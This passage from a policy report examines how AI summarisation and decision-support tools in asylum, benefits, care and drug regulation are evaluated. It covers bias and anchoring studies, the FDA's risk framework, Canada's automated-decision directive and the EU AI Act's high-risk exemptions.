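The Home Office maintains that trained caseworkers make every asylum decision and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. It has also promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that the department's routine quality checks cover whether they have considered every document.

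If caseworkers do read the whole transcript, a bad summary should do less harm, because the missing fact is there. But then the 23 minutes they save on reviewing it are harder to explain. The summary may simply remind them what the claim is about, since they often return to a transcript some time after the interview. Users in the pilot described it as a refresher. Caseworkers may instead be reading less closely. The Home Office reports how long they took but not how much of each transcript they read, so its evaluation doesn't show which explanation is right.

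In Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson set out the opposing case. They argue that both tools write new text and may "filter out" crucial information, a phrase quoted in EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*. The law requires a caseworker to consider all the relevant evidence, but one who relies on a summary may miss some of it or decide the claim on a mistaken fact. Applicants are well placed to catch such mistakes because they gave the interview, but the department neither tells them that it uses AI nor shows them the summary. The barristers conclude that failing to tell them is likely to be unlawful.

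They also argue that the department has a duty to learn enough about the tools before relying on them. This would include testing their accuracy, their effect on the quality of decisions and the risk of bias, and asking whether a method without AI could save the same time. The sample-size calculation gives this argument some support, since the pilots could not have detected a moderate fall in quality.

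A campaign group commissioned the opinion from lawyers, and it carries no authority of its own. Its argument about missed evidence is strongest if caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript, and much weaker if they read both. The borders inspectorate might be able to find out which they do by watching them work. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools while choosing its inspections for next year, but has not confirmed that it will look at them.

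### What summaries of care records leave out

The Home Office compared outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but it had too few cases to test for most other kinds of bias. An evaluator can look for bias without thousands of decisions by changing one personal detail in a record, leaving the rest alone and seeing whether the summary changes.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used the records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Social workers had written an account of each person's needs in 200 to 500 words. Rickman used a language model to make a second version of each account that changed only the person's gender. He left out cases in which gender made a real difference, such as those involving a mastectomy or domestic violence, and discarded pairs that did not match sentence by sentence.

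Four models then summarised every version at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 dated from 2024, while Google's T5 and Meta's BART dated from 2019 and served as a benchmark. Since the paired accounts described identical needs, any consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries had to come from the model.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference in the themes or words it used. BART and T5 showed some. Gemma showed the most:

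| Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text", as in "The text describes…" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The pairs of summaries show what these counts can mean for one person. Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. Given the same record with the gender changed, it described a woman who was independent and able to look after herself "despite her limitations". In another pair, the man's summary named delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, which the woman's summary called "subsequent health complications".

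Rickman also checked whether the models invented illnesses. He searched every summary for 54 medical terms, nearly 1.6 million checks in all, and found only 18 cases where a summary named a condition that was not in the record. Most of the difference therefore came from summaries leaving out women's conditions. An evaluator who checked only whether each statement in a summary was true would have found very little wrong with Gemma.

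The averages understate what could happen in a single case. Gemma used only about 5 per cent more physical-health terms for men, but a care manager decides about one person at a time. BART once ended a woman's summary with the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which was absent from the man's. It used the word "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few for the difference to be statistically significant, but Rickman notes that even one such remark could affect what a care professional does. Some of these individual differences will be chance, because a language model can summarise the same text differently on different runs, but a chance omission can still affect the applicant whose needs were left out.

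The study measured only the text of the summaries, which no care manager read or used to allocate hours of care. Rickman doubts that an in-person assessment would completely undo the effect, which is plausible but untested. The models were small and are now old, and the records were much shorter than a full care file. Another study he cites found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material based on Wikipedia. A council should therefore run this kind of test on its own tool and records instead of choosing a model because it did well here.

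### Reading the summary first

Whether a summary's wording changes a decision depends partly on when the caseworker reads it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised shopping experiment with 278 people. Participants read a description of a product, such as a camera or a dog lead, and rated it on a five-point scale. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews, which the researchers had edited to be clearly positive or clearly negative, followed by four of the reviews. The other half saw the reviews first. Everyone rated the product again after each step.

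A summary moved participants' attitude to the product about 0.9 points in its own direction when they saw it first, and about 0.4 points when they had already read the reviews. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. The reviews had about the same influence whether participants read them before or after the summary, and they could overturn an impression the summary had created. When the summary and reviews conflicted, participants moved further towards the reviews.

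This gives the Home Office's position some support, because it suggests that people who read the source can correct a misleading summary. But four product reviews take a minute or two to read, and everyone in the experiment saw them. A caseworker with a 50-page transcript and a target to meet may read it less thoroughly.

The experiment also casts doubt on interviews as a test of over-reliance. The AI summary moved participants more than the reviews did in 27 to 28 per cent of the ratings, but participants ranked it as the more helpful of the two in only 15.6 per cent. This suggests that people can underestimate how much a summary has affected them, although helpfulness is not quite the same as influence and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Some of the Home Office's 11 interviewees may therefore have been wrong, even if sincere, when they said the summaries had no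 influence on them.

A larger experiment found a weaker effect of position. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*) showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues, with an AI summary at the top of the page, in the middle or absent. People who saw a summary moved towards its point of view. Placing it at the top moved their attitudes a little further than placing it in the middle, but had no significant effect on what they intended to do or which policies they supported. The layout may explain the smaller effect, since participants could see the summary and the other results on the same page, whereas Wang and colleagues revealed them one at a time.

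Neither experiment involved caseworkers, whose training and legal duties might make them more careful. An office could test this by randomly assigning some caseworkers to see the summary only after they had read the file and written down their initial view. That would reduce the time saved, so the office would need to measure both the time and the effect on decisions.

### Errors that pass into later summaries

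A mistake in a summary can affect later decisions too. If the benefits office files the summary with the case, the tool may use it as evidence the next time the person applies.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, studied this with 300 hospital records. One language model rewrote a passage in a doctor's or nurse's note and added a diagnosis, worded as unconfirmed, that appeared nowhere else in the record. A second model then summarised the whole record. For comparison, it also summarised a version with the same rewritten passage but no added diagnosis.

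The added diagnosis reappeared in 24.6 per cent of the second model's summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1 per cent when it was one that rarely does. Among five other models that the researchers tested, the rate for related diagnoses ranged from 5.8 to 31.2 per cent. The rate fell when a different model wrote the false entries, apparently because those entries were shorter.

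The second model almost always repeated the unfounded diagnosis as a possibility and stated it as fact in at most 0.6 per cent of cases. The standard scores for summary quality did not change detectably, because one extra phrase makes little difference to a score for a whole document.

A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. He agreed with the automated judge on 22, but thought only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 had reached the later summary, and he rated five of the seven as likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. These are very small numbers. The researchers also planted the errors, so the percentages measure how often an error survives once it is in the record, not how often AI tools put one there.

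In a separate test, they inserted AI-written summaries into the records without planting any errors. Later summaries became slightly worse, and the effect grew with the amount of inserted text. When AI summaries made up half the record, accuracy fell by a little under half a point on a five-point scale, compared with inserting the same amount of copied notes or standard filler. Notes that the AI had merely reworded did not have this effect, so the likely cause is what the AI selected and left out, not its writing style.

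The same thing could happen in asylum casework. In March 2026, Norris told Parliament that the Home Office was working on an AI assistant to help caseworkers write asylum letters. He did not say whether it would use the interview summaries. If it does, a refusal letter could repeat a summary's mistake, and a manager would not catch it by checking the letter against the summary.

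## Scaling the evidence to influence and consequence

The Home Office would have to check thousands of decisions to detect a moderate fall in quality from its asylum summariser. Few organisations could do that for every AI tool they use. If they divided their checking equally among ten tools, they would learn too little about the dangerous ones.

Regulators often ask for more evidence where a tool could do more harm. The potential harm depends on the tool's influence on the decision and on the consequences if that decision is wrong.

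A tool's influence limits both the harm and the good it can do. Suppose a tool changes the decision in 2 per cent of the benefits office's 10,000 cases. It can cause at most 200 wrong decisions, because caseworkers would have decided the other 9,800 cases the same way without it. For the same reason, it can prevent at most 200 of the office's 400 errors. So a supplier can't claim both that a tool has too little influence to need testing and that it will greatly improve decisions, though the tool might still save time.

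### Seven steps for drug companies

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies this idea to drugs. It is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and does not cover the agency's own tools, such as Elsa. The FDA drew on more than 500 submissions with AI components received since 2016 to write it.

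The FDA guidance is not binding, and the agency had not finalised it by late July 2026, when a US health department database still listed it as a draft. The FDA's own page labelled it "Not for implementation" in March.

Companies may leave out AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as drafting a submission, as long as it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. This is close to the distinction between efficiency losses and decision-level errors.

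For everything else, a company begins by writing down the "question of interest", the specific question or decision that the model will help with. It then describes the "context of use", which covers what the model does, how the company will use the output and what other evidence it will consider. The third step is to rate "model risk", which combines two separate ratings:

- **Model influence** is how much the model's evidence contributes relative to the other evidence.
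- **Decision consequence** is how serious the harm from a wrong answer would be, taking account of its severity and its probability.

The company has to judge consequence without regard to how it uses the model, so it can't lower that rating by promising that someone will check the output. The FDA adds in a footnote that some risk tools also include how easy the harm is to detect. A benefits office would do well to include this, since a wrongly refused applicant may never learn that the decision was wrong.

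In one of the guidance's two invented examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so all participants in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants from their initial characteristics and laboratory results, and send them home. The question of interest is which participants don't need to stay. The decision would rest on the model alone, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment, so the consequence is also high, and so is the model risk.

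Drug B is an injection that comes in vials holding several doses. The manufacturer wants to use AI to inspect images of every vial and find any with the wrong volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

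The rating for Drug B is less secure than it looks. Suppose that 1 per cent of the vials in a large batch are underfilled, the AI misses all of them, and the manufacturer measures 50 vials. The chance that the sample includes even one underfilled vial is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39,

or 39 per cent. Most such batches would pass both checks. The sample is decent evidence about the batch, but for a vial that nobody measured, the AI may be the only check. The FDA doesn't give a sample size, so a real manufacturer might do better than this. The benefits office would have the same problem if its managers rechecked 50 decisions and called the tool's influence low. They would learn something about average quality, but they would not protect the people whose files they left alone.

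### From a risk rating to a test

The fourth step is to write a "credibility assessment plan", which sets out how the company will show that the model is good enough for its context of use. The plan describes the model, the data used to build it, how the developers trained it and how they will evaluate it. The company should test the model on data not used in development, for example from a different clinical trial or health system, and show that those data resemble the cases the model will be used on. It should report every performance estimate with a confidence interval, the range within which the true figure plausibly lies.

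When a person works with the model, the FDA wants the company to evaluate "the performance of the human-AI team", not just the model alone. For the benefits office, this would mean measuring the caseworkers' decisions.

The agency may request minimal information about some low-risk models, but everything on its list and more for a high-risk one. It also expects stricter pass marks for high-risk models. But it gives no error limits or sample sizes, and its two examples stop at the third step.

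Drug A shows how much data stricter evidence might require. Because everyone stayed in hospital in the earlier trials, the company knows who had the reaction. Suppose it tests the model on participants from a separate trial, and none of the 300 people rated low risk had the reaction. If the true rate were *p*, the probability of seeing no reactions among *n* people would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so seeing no reactions among 300 people is still compatible with a rate of about 1 in 100. To rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 low-risk participants and no reactions. The required sample size is therefore inversely proportional to the tolerable rate of harm.

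The fifth step is to carry out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the agency. The sixth is to report the results and any departures from the plan. In the seventh, the company and the agency decide whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can do more testing, improve the model with more data, add controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the proposed use. It can also add other evidence so that less depends on the model.

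Few drug trials are likely to have 3,000 low-risk participants, so adding evidence may be the practical choice for Drug A. For instance, a blood test some hours after the dose, if one existed, could show whether a participant was safe to leave. The benefits office could check a tool's reading of payslips against tax records. A signature from a caseworker who has seen only the tool's output would not reduce the tool's influence, because the FDA defines influence relative to other evidence and the caseworker has none to add.

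### Medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a simpler scheme in 2014 for software that is itself a medical device. The scheme categorizes software by how its output is used and how serious the patient's condition is, with Category IV the highest.

| Use of the output | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
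|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing or treating | IV | III | II |
| Driving care | III | II | I |
| Informing care | II | I | I |

Software diagnoses or treats if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It drives care if the output guides the next test or treatment, for example by picking out patients who may have early signs of a disease. It informs care if the output adds to what a clinician knows but won't lead to action soon.

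Under the forum's later guidance on clinical evaluation, the manufacturer has to show that the software's output is medically relevant to the condition, that the software processes its input correctly, and that the results achieve the intended purpose in the patients concerned. Independent review of this evidence matters more for software in the higher categories.

The two schemes define influence slightly differently. The FDA bases its rating on what other evidence there is, while the forum bases its rating on what the output is for. Under the forum's scheme, a summary that a doctor reads before choosing a treatment would usually count as informing care, even if the doctor reads nothing else.

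### Canada's four levels

Canada has a graded scheme for systems used in federal government decisions. The scheme covers tools that assist an officer as well as those that decide alone, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Departments determine a system's level by completing the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* at the start of design and again before launch.

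The requirements for each level come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The last three rows of the table follow the 2023 text of the directive.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
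| Usual effects of a decision | Reversible, brief | Likely reversible, short-term | Hard to reverse, ongoing | Irreversible, perpetual |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
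| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, so some details in the table, especially on approval, may have changed. Higher levels still require more peer review and human involvement.

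Departments must test their systems and monitor the outcomes at every level, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists this among the requirements that don't vary. It is mainly supervision and scrutiny that increase with the level. Reviewers assess the department's documents and don't necessarily reproduce its results, so a Level IV system could have two expert reports but no more test cases than a Level II system.

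The questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, including 52 for impact, 8 for the type of decision and 55 for the data that the system uses. Oddly, a system with full marks for impact and decision type but none elsewhere would score 60 points, or 36 per cent, which is Level II. A real system making grave decisions would score points elsewhere, for example by using personal information, but it would need about 26 more to reach Level III.

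Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risk. If it earns at least 80 per cent of these points, it can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. A system with 90 risk points, or 53 per cent, is at Level III, where a person has to make the final decision. The deduction would bring it down to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, which is Level II, where the 2023 text allows the system to decide alone. The department would have earned the deduction through consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures, which are worth having but don't show how many decisions are wrong.

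If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. Not knowing the answer to a risk question therefore lowers the system's level. Peer reviewers are supposed to catch wrong answers and confirm the level first, but they examine only systems that the department has placed at Level II or above, so they don't see a system wrongly placed at Level I. The department must publish its completed questionnaire, so an outsider could still spot the mistake.

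### One model in four roles

Suppose the benefits office uses the same language model to draft letters, summarise files, recommend outcomes or decide applications. Only Canada's directive was written for this kind of work, so the other schemes apply by analogy. Assume that a wrong refusal is high-consequence in the FDA's terms and "serious" in the device regulators' grid.

| Role | FDA's logic | Device regulators' logic | Canada's directive |
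|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Outside, if letters can't affect the outcome | Outside | Probably outside |
| Summarising | Medium risk if caseworkers rely mainly on the file, high if they rely on the summary | Category I | Covered if it supports the decision |
| Recommending | High risk, unless caseworkers weigh enough other evidence | Category II | Covered |
| Deciding | High risk | Category III | Covered, but not permitted at Levels III and IV |

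For drafting, the office could rely mostly on time logs and staff feedback. It would still have to check appeal deadlines and instructions, but the schemes would add little unless an error there could affect the outcome.

The schemes differ most over **summarising**. If the office followed the device regulators' reasoning, it would show that the tool handles records correctly and would need little outside review. Under the FDA's reasoning, it would compare caseworkers' decisions with and without the summary, and the test would have to be much stricter if caseworkers don't read the file. The FDA's approach fits better here, as the case of the missing overtime letter shows.

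For **recommending**, the office would need a set of cases that the developer had not used and whose correct outcomes are known. It would measure wrongful denials and wrongful approvals separately in the caseworkers' final decisions. Under the device regulators' logic, the office would also have to show that the tool works for its own applicants, including those with irregular pay. If caseworkers accept each "refuse" or "approve" without question, the tool's role is closer to diagnosing or treating than to driving, and the category should rise from II to III.

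If the tool **decides** alone, its own accuracy is the right measure because nobody changes its output. The supplier's model would make more wrong decisions than caseworkers do without AI, so the office could reject it on accuracy alone. A better model would need a large test, strict limits on wrongful denials and regular monitoring after launch.

Canada's directive doesn't assign levels according to a system's role. The office could use the same model on the same data for summaries and recommendations, give nearly the same answers to the questionnaire, and get the same level for both. At Level II, an expert would review the system and it could decide applications alone, but at Level III it could not do so even with excellent test results. A drug company, by contrast, can try to justify a high-risk use with better evidence.

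A fixed rule has the advantage that a department can't use a flattering test to avoid it. But requiring a person to make the decision helps only if that person can find the tool's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advises that high-risk processing needs more formal and robust human oversight. It adds that how well oversight works depends heavily on its design and on how it is carried out in practice.

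### Declared and actual influence

All three schemes begin with someone's description of how people will use the tool, which gives its *declared* influence. Its *actual* influence is how often its output changes decisions, and the two can differ widely.

The benefits office might declare that its summariser has low influence because caseworkers must read the whole file. If they read only the summary in a fifth of cases, the summary would be the main evidence in 2,000 cases a year. If it left out a decisive fact in 5 per cent of those, the office could make 100 wrong decisions a year with a tool it had classed as a reading aid. The Home Office's position on its own summariser depends on the same untested assumption.

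The order of the FDA's steps makes it harder to correct a rating that understates a model's influence. A company uses expert judgement to rate influence in the third step and tests the model in the fifth. If the rating is too low, the test is lighter and less likely to reveal the mistake. Suppliers and offices also have an incentive to choose the lower rating because it saves them work.

The company doesn't have to make this judgement alone. The FDA "strongly encourages" companies to discuss the rating with it early, and its staff can object. Canada uses outside reviewers from Level II upwards. These checks should catch implausible claims, such as calling a tool advisory when nobody can overrule it. Australia's aged-care tool would fail on that point. Outside review is much less likely to reveal that caseworkers have stopped opening files, because that won't be in the documents.

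A better reply is to measure influence before choosing the main test. The office can give similar caseworkers the same files with and without the tool's output and see how often their decisions differ, allowing for the usual disagreement between caseworkers. Such experiments don't require the office to know the right answer in each case, and they are cheaper than establishing it for thousands of cases. Until it has a measurement, the office could treat influence as high. That would delay some harmless tools, but it would give the supplier a reason to measure it.

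Defenders are also right that grading systems by their declared influence is better than not grading them. Even a rough rating separates a tool that writes letters from one that refuses applications, so the office can focus most of its checking on refusals.

### Influence that grows with trust

An accurate measurement can go out of date. Suppose the supplier's tool makes 500 wrong recommendations a year, and during the pilot caseworkers catch them at a rate of 300 a year. If they never overrule a correct recommendation, 200 wrong decisions remain, well under the office's limit of 350. A year later the caseworkers have got used to the tool and catch only 100 a year. Although the tool is still right 95 per cent of the time, the office now makes 400 wrong decisions a year, as many as it made without AI.

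Monitoring the model alone would miss a change in how much people rely on it. The FDA asks for continued checks where a model stays in use, especially in drug manufacturing, and wants companies to plan what would trigger retesting. But it is mainly concerned with changes in the model, its data or the manufacturing process, all of which could stay the same while people's reliance on the model changes.

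Canada's scheme partly accounts for growing trust in a system. Departments must review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's function or scope changes. Growing trust changes neither, so only the scheduled review would detect it, and only if someone looked at what caseworkers were doing. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments also record complaints and human overrides and use them to find problems. A fall in the share of recommendations that caseworkers override would at least prompt the office to ask whether the tool had improved or caseworkers had stopped checking.

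Staff don't always come to trust a tool more over time, and a tool such as Elsa has less influence on those who double-check its answers. The measurement is worth repeating whether or not trust grows, and also when an office gives a tool a new role.

### Small decisions in large numbers

Rating consequence one decision at a time can hide a large total loss. A tool that decides who gets a single £40 fuel payment might handle a million applications from eligible households and wrongly refuse 2 per cent of them, so 20,000 households would lose £800,000 between them. Another tool might advise on one grant of £100,000 and have a 5 per cent chance of causing the wrong choice, an expected loss of £5,000. An evaluator who looked only at the consequence of each decision would probably demand more evidence for the grant tool.

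Someone could defend that choice by saying that harms don't simply add up. Most households can absorb the loss of £40, and 20,000 such losses are not the same as one person losing their home. This is a fair objection to adding up pounds, but 20,000 wrong refusals still matter, and some of those households will be short of money for heating.

How much an office can learn from testing a tool depends partly on how many comparable decisions there are. Checking 3,000 fuel payments costs about the same whether the tool decides ten thousand or a million of them, so the cost per decision falls as the volume rises. The office can therefore afford to test the fuel-payment tool thoroughly, even though each mistake is small. It can't learn much about a one-off grant by repeated testing, because there may be few comparable cases. For such a grant, it makes more sense to reduce the tool's influence, for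 example by having two people assess the application before they see the tool's advice.

The existing schemes can take some account of volume. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews when a system handles many cases or affects many people. Under the FDA's approach, an office could phrase its question of interest as "How many eligible households will we refuse this winter?" instead of "Is this household eligible?" A wrong answer to the broader question could affect 20,000 households, which would justify a higher consequence rating. But the office chooses the question, and it can reduce the testing required by choosing the narrower one.

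## Where the law draws the line

The FDA and Canada ask for more evidence or supervision as the risk rises. Laws on automated decisions more often set a threshold, and most duties to test a tool apply only above it. The threshold usually depends on some version of material influence, the legal idea that an output affects the substance of a decision. The benefits office has to test the summariser only if the tool meets that threshold.

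The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, sets an unusually detailed threshold for classing a tool as high-risk. It places duties on "providers", who develop a tool or have it developed, and on "deployers", who use it.

### The list of high-risk uses

A tool can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. The first applies to regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices. The second matters more for approvals and allocation, and applies only to the specific uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and asylum, and justice and elections.

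Point 5(a) is the relevant one for a benefits office. It covers tools that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits or services, including healthcare and social housing, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also covers tools used to decide how much support a person gets.

The list leaves out some important decisions, including planning permission and the approval of medicines. The high-risk duties therefore probably wouldn't apply to a European council that used a tool to recommend refusing planning applications. The Act also applies only to AI, and some automated systems are too simple to count as AI. If Australia's aged-care tool is a fixed scoring formula, a similar tool in the EU might fall outside the Act altogether, even if nobody could override its results.

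The main guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that they were still a draft in mid-November. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year, so the examples below could still change.

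### Four exemptions

A tool on the list can still escape the high-risk duties. Under Article 6(3), its provider can exempt it by showing that it does at least one of four things:

- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders or finding duplicates.
- (b) It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by correcting the grammar in a finished decision.
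- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching documents.

The European Commission reads all four narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Under (a), a tool may put payslips in a folder, but it may not score them or label them "useful" and "less useful". Under (b), it may tidy a caseworker's decision but not propose a substantially different one. Under (c), it may flag to a reviewer that a refusal looks inconsistent with earlier cases and explain the discrepancy, but it may not derive criteria from those cases and use them to propose a new outcome.

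Exemption (d) is the hardest to apply. The Commission says the decisive factor is the task's role in the decision-making process and its "proximity to the final human decision". A preparatory task comes before the assessment, supplies only general input, and should have very little potential to distort what follows. A tool that makes a specific recommendation or evaluates the case plays a decisive role, so the exemption doesn't cover it. For example, a caseworker who receives "Refuse, income above the limit" only has to agree, but would still have to apply a list of relevant regulations to the applicant.

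The exemptions are based on the assumption that such tools don't materially influence decisions. Recital 53, part of the Act's introductory text, explains this as having no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making. It is less clear whether a provider has to prove this separately. Secure Privacy treats it as a second test alongside the four conditions. Under the Commission's draft, meeting one condition is enough, but the provider has to interpret that condition in light of the requirement about influence. If an indexing tool seemed preparatory but turned out to change many decisions, it would clearly lose its exemption under Secure Privacy's reading, while its provider would have more room to argue for keeping the exemption under the draft.

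A provider can't use any of the exemptions for a listed tool that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, economic situation or reliability. Grouping applicants by age isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting which of them will commit fraud is. A tool that uses a woman's payslips to classify her as too well off for a benefit is probably profiling her too.

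Profiling can make a tool high-risk even when the people profiled are not applicants. In one of the draft's examples, a tool looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It might have qualified for the exemption under (c), but profiling the recruiters makes it high-risk. A benefits office that uses a tool to audit refusals could lose its exemption in the same way if it also used the tool to rate its caseworkers.

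### Similar tools on opposite sides

The European Commission illustrates the boundary with examples, many of which fall into pairs.

| Exempt, or outside the listed use | High-risk |
|---|---|
| Writing a neutral summary of an asylum interview | Signalling whether the applicant's story is credible |
| Summarising medical reports that the official must also review | Answering an official's legal questions about a particular applicant |
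| Saying which official should assess an application | Ranking applicants for social housing or home care |
| Highlighting word-for-word differences between two statements | Identifying differences that bear on the applicant's credibility |
| Organising CVs in a searchable database | Scoring candidates for a shortlist |

The interview summariser counts as preparatory if it doesn't suggest an outcome or advise on next steps. It loses the exemption if it adds something the applicant did not say, assesses credibility, or connects the applicant's statements to the law. A tool that produces credibility signals is high-risk because the official relies on them to decide whether the applicant qualifies.

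The legal chatbot is high-risk because it tailors its answers to one person's eligibility, even though the official remains responsible for the decision. The draft exempts two similar tools, one that looks up facts such as the applicant's age and another that lists legal provisions and internal guidelines without analysing the case. So a tool that helps an official find the law becomes high-risk if it also applies the law to the applicant.

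The AI Act doesn't govern British asylum decisions, but the Home Office's policy-search tool shows how fine this distinction can be. The tool resembles the exempt reference tool when a caseworker asks how journalists are generally treated in a country, but it resembles the high-risk chatbot when the caseworker asks whether a journalist with the applicant's history would be safe there. Because the same software answers both questions, a provider that wanted the exemption would have to restrict what users can ask as well as describe the tool carefully.

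Point 5(a) covers prioritising applicants, which affects who gets help and when, but not routing a file to an official, which involves no judgement about eligibility. By the same reasoning, the draft treats a tool that flags benefit applications for a fraud check as high-risk. A person investigates every flagged case, but the flag can delay or suspend a payment. The draft also classes as high-risk a tool that assesses whether an outside body should examine a healthcare application in depth, even though an official decides whether to send it.

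### Adding a person or splitting the tool

A provider can't make a listed tool low-risk by requiring a person to approve its output. The European Commission says that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it doesn't change what the tool is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status. In one recruitment example, recruiters can override a tool's rankings, but the tool is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions.

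A provider may, however, cite human involvement as evidence that the tool's task is procedural or preparatory. The tool that summarises medical reports is exempt partly because the official "must review the relevant information in the reports". A tool that transcribes and summarises benefits interviews is also exempt, provided that the official attended the interview and can check the summary.

These examples are hard to reconcile with the claim that adding a person changes nothing. They make more sense if the Commission distinguishes between a person who forms their own view from the original evidence and one who approves a finished recommendation. In that case, the exemption depends on officials actually reading the evidence.

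Providers can't avoid the duties by splitting a tool into parts either. Suppose the benefits office buys three programs. The first extracts income from payslips, the second compares it with the income limit, and the third writes the result in a summary. A provider might say that each performs only a narrow procedural task. Under the draft, the programs count as one system if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, even if one of them would have been exempt on its own. The same rule applies to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of linked actions.

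In the draft's border control example, an AI system calculates how often travellers on different routes overstay their visas. An ordinary rule-based program then applies those rates to named travellers and sends some for extra checks. Neither part is high-risk alone, but the combination is. A component can keep its exemption only if it is separable and doesn't feed material into the assessment of a case. An appointment scheduler would probably keep its exemption, but the payslip reader would not.

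### Who classifies the tool

Providers classify their own tools, mainly by "intended purpose", the use they describe in their instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission warns that ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material promotes them.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that an organisation can become a provider by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. A benefits office that asked an ordinary chat assistant to recommend refusals could therefore take on the provider's duties as well as its own, even if it had developed nothing.

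To claim an exemption from the high-risk rules, a provider has to write an assessment and register the tool in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, require the provider to comply with the rules, and fine a provider that misclassified a tool to avoid the rules. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the tool's purpose, why it is on the high-risk list, which exemption applies, and why the tool does not profile people. The Commission does not ask providers to measure how often the tool changes decisions.

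The classification therefore rests largely on how much influence the provider says the tool has. Legal 500 disagrees about the draft's employment rules, saying that the tool's actual influence is the key consideration. Some examples support this, including a background-check tool that is high-risk partly because its output heavily affects which candidates advance "in practice", even though people formally review them. But the provider has to classify a tool before anyone uses it, when it can only predict what people will do. If caseworkers later stop opening the file, the provider's description can remain unchanged.

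### Duties for high-risk tools

The provider of a high-risk tool must test it before putting it on the market, using measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. The tool must also log events automatically so that people can trace its operation. Under Article 14, the provider must design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

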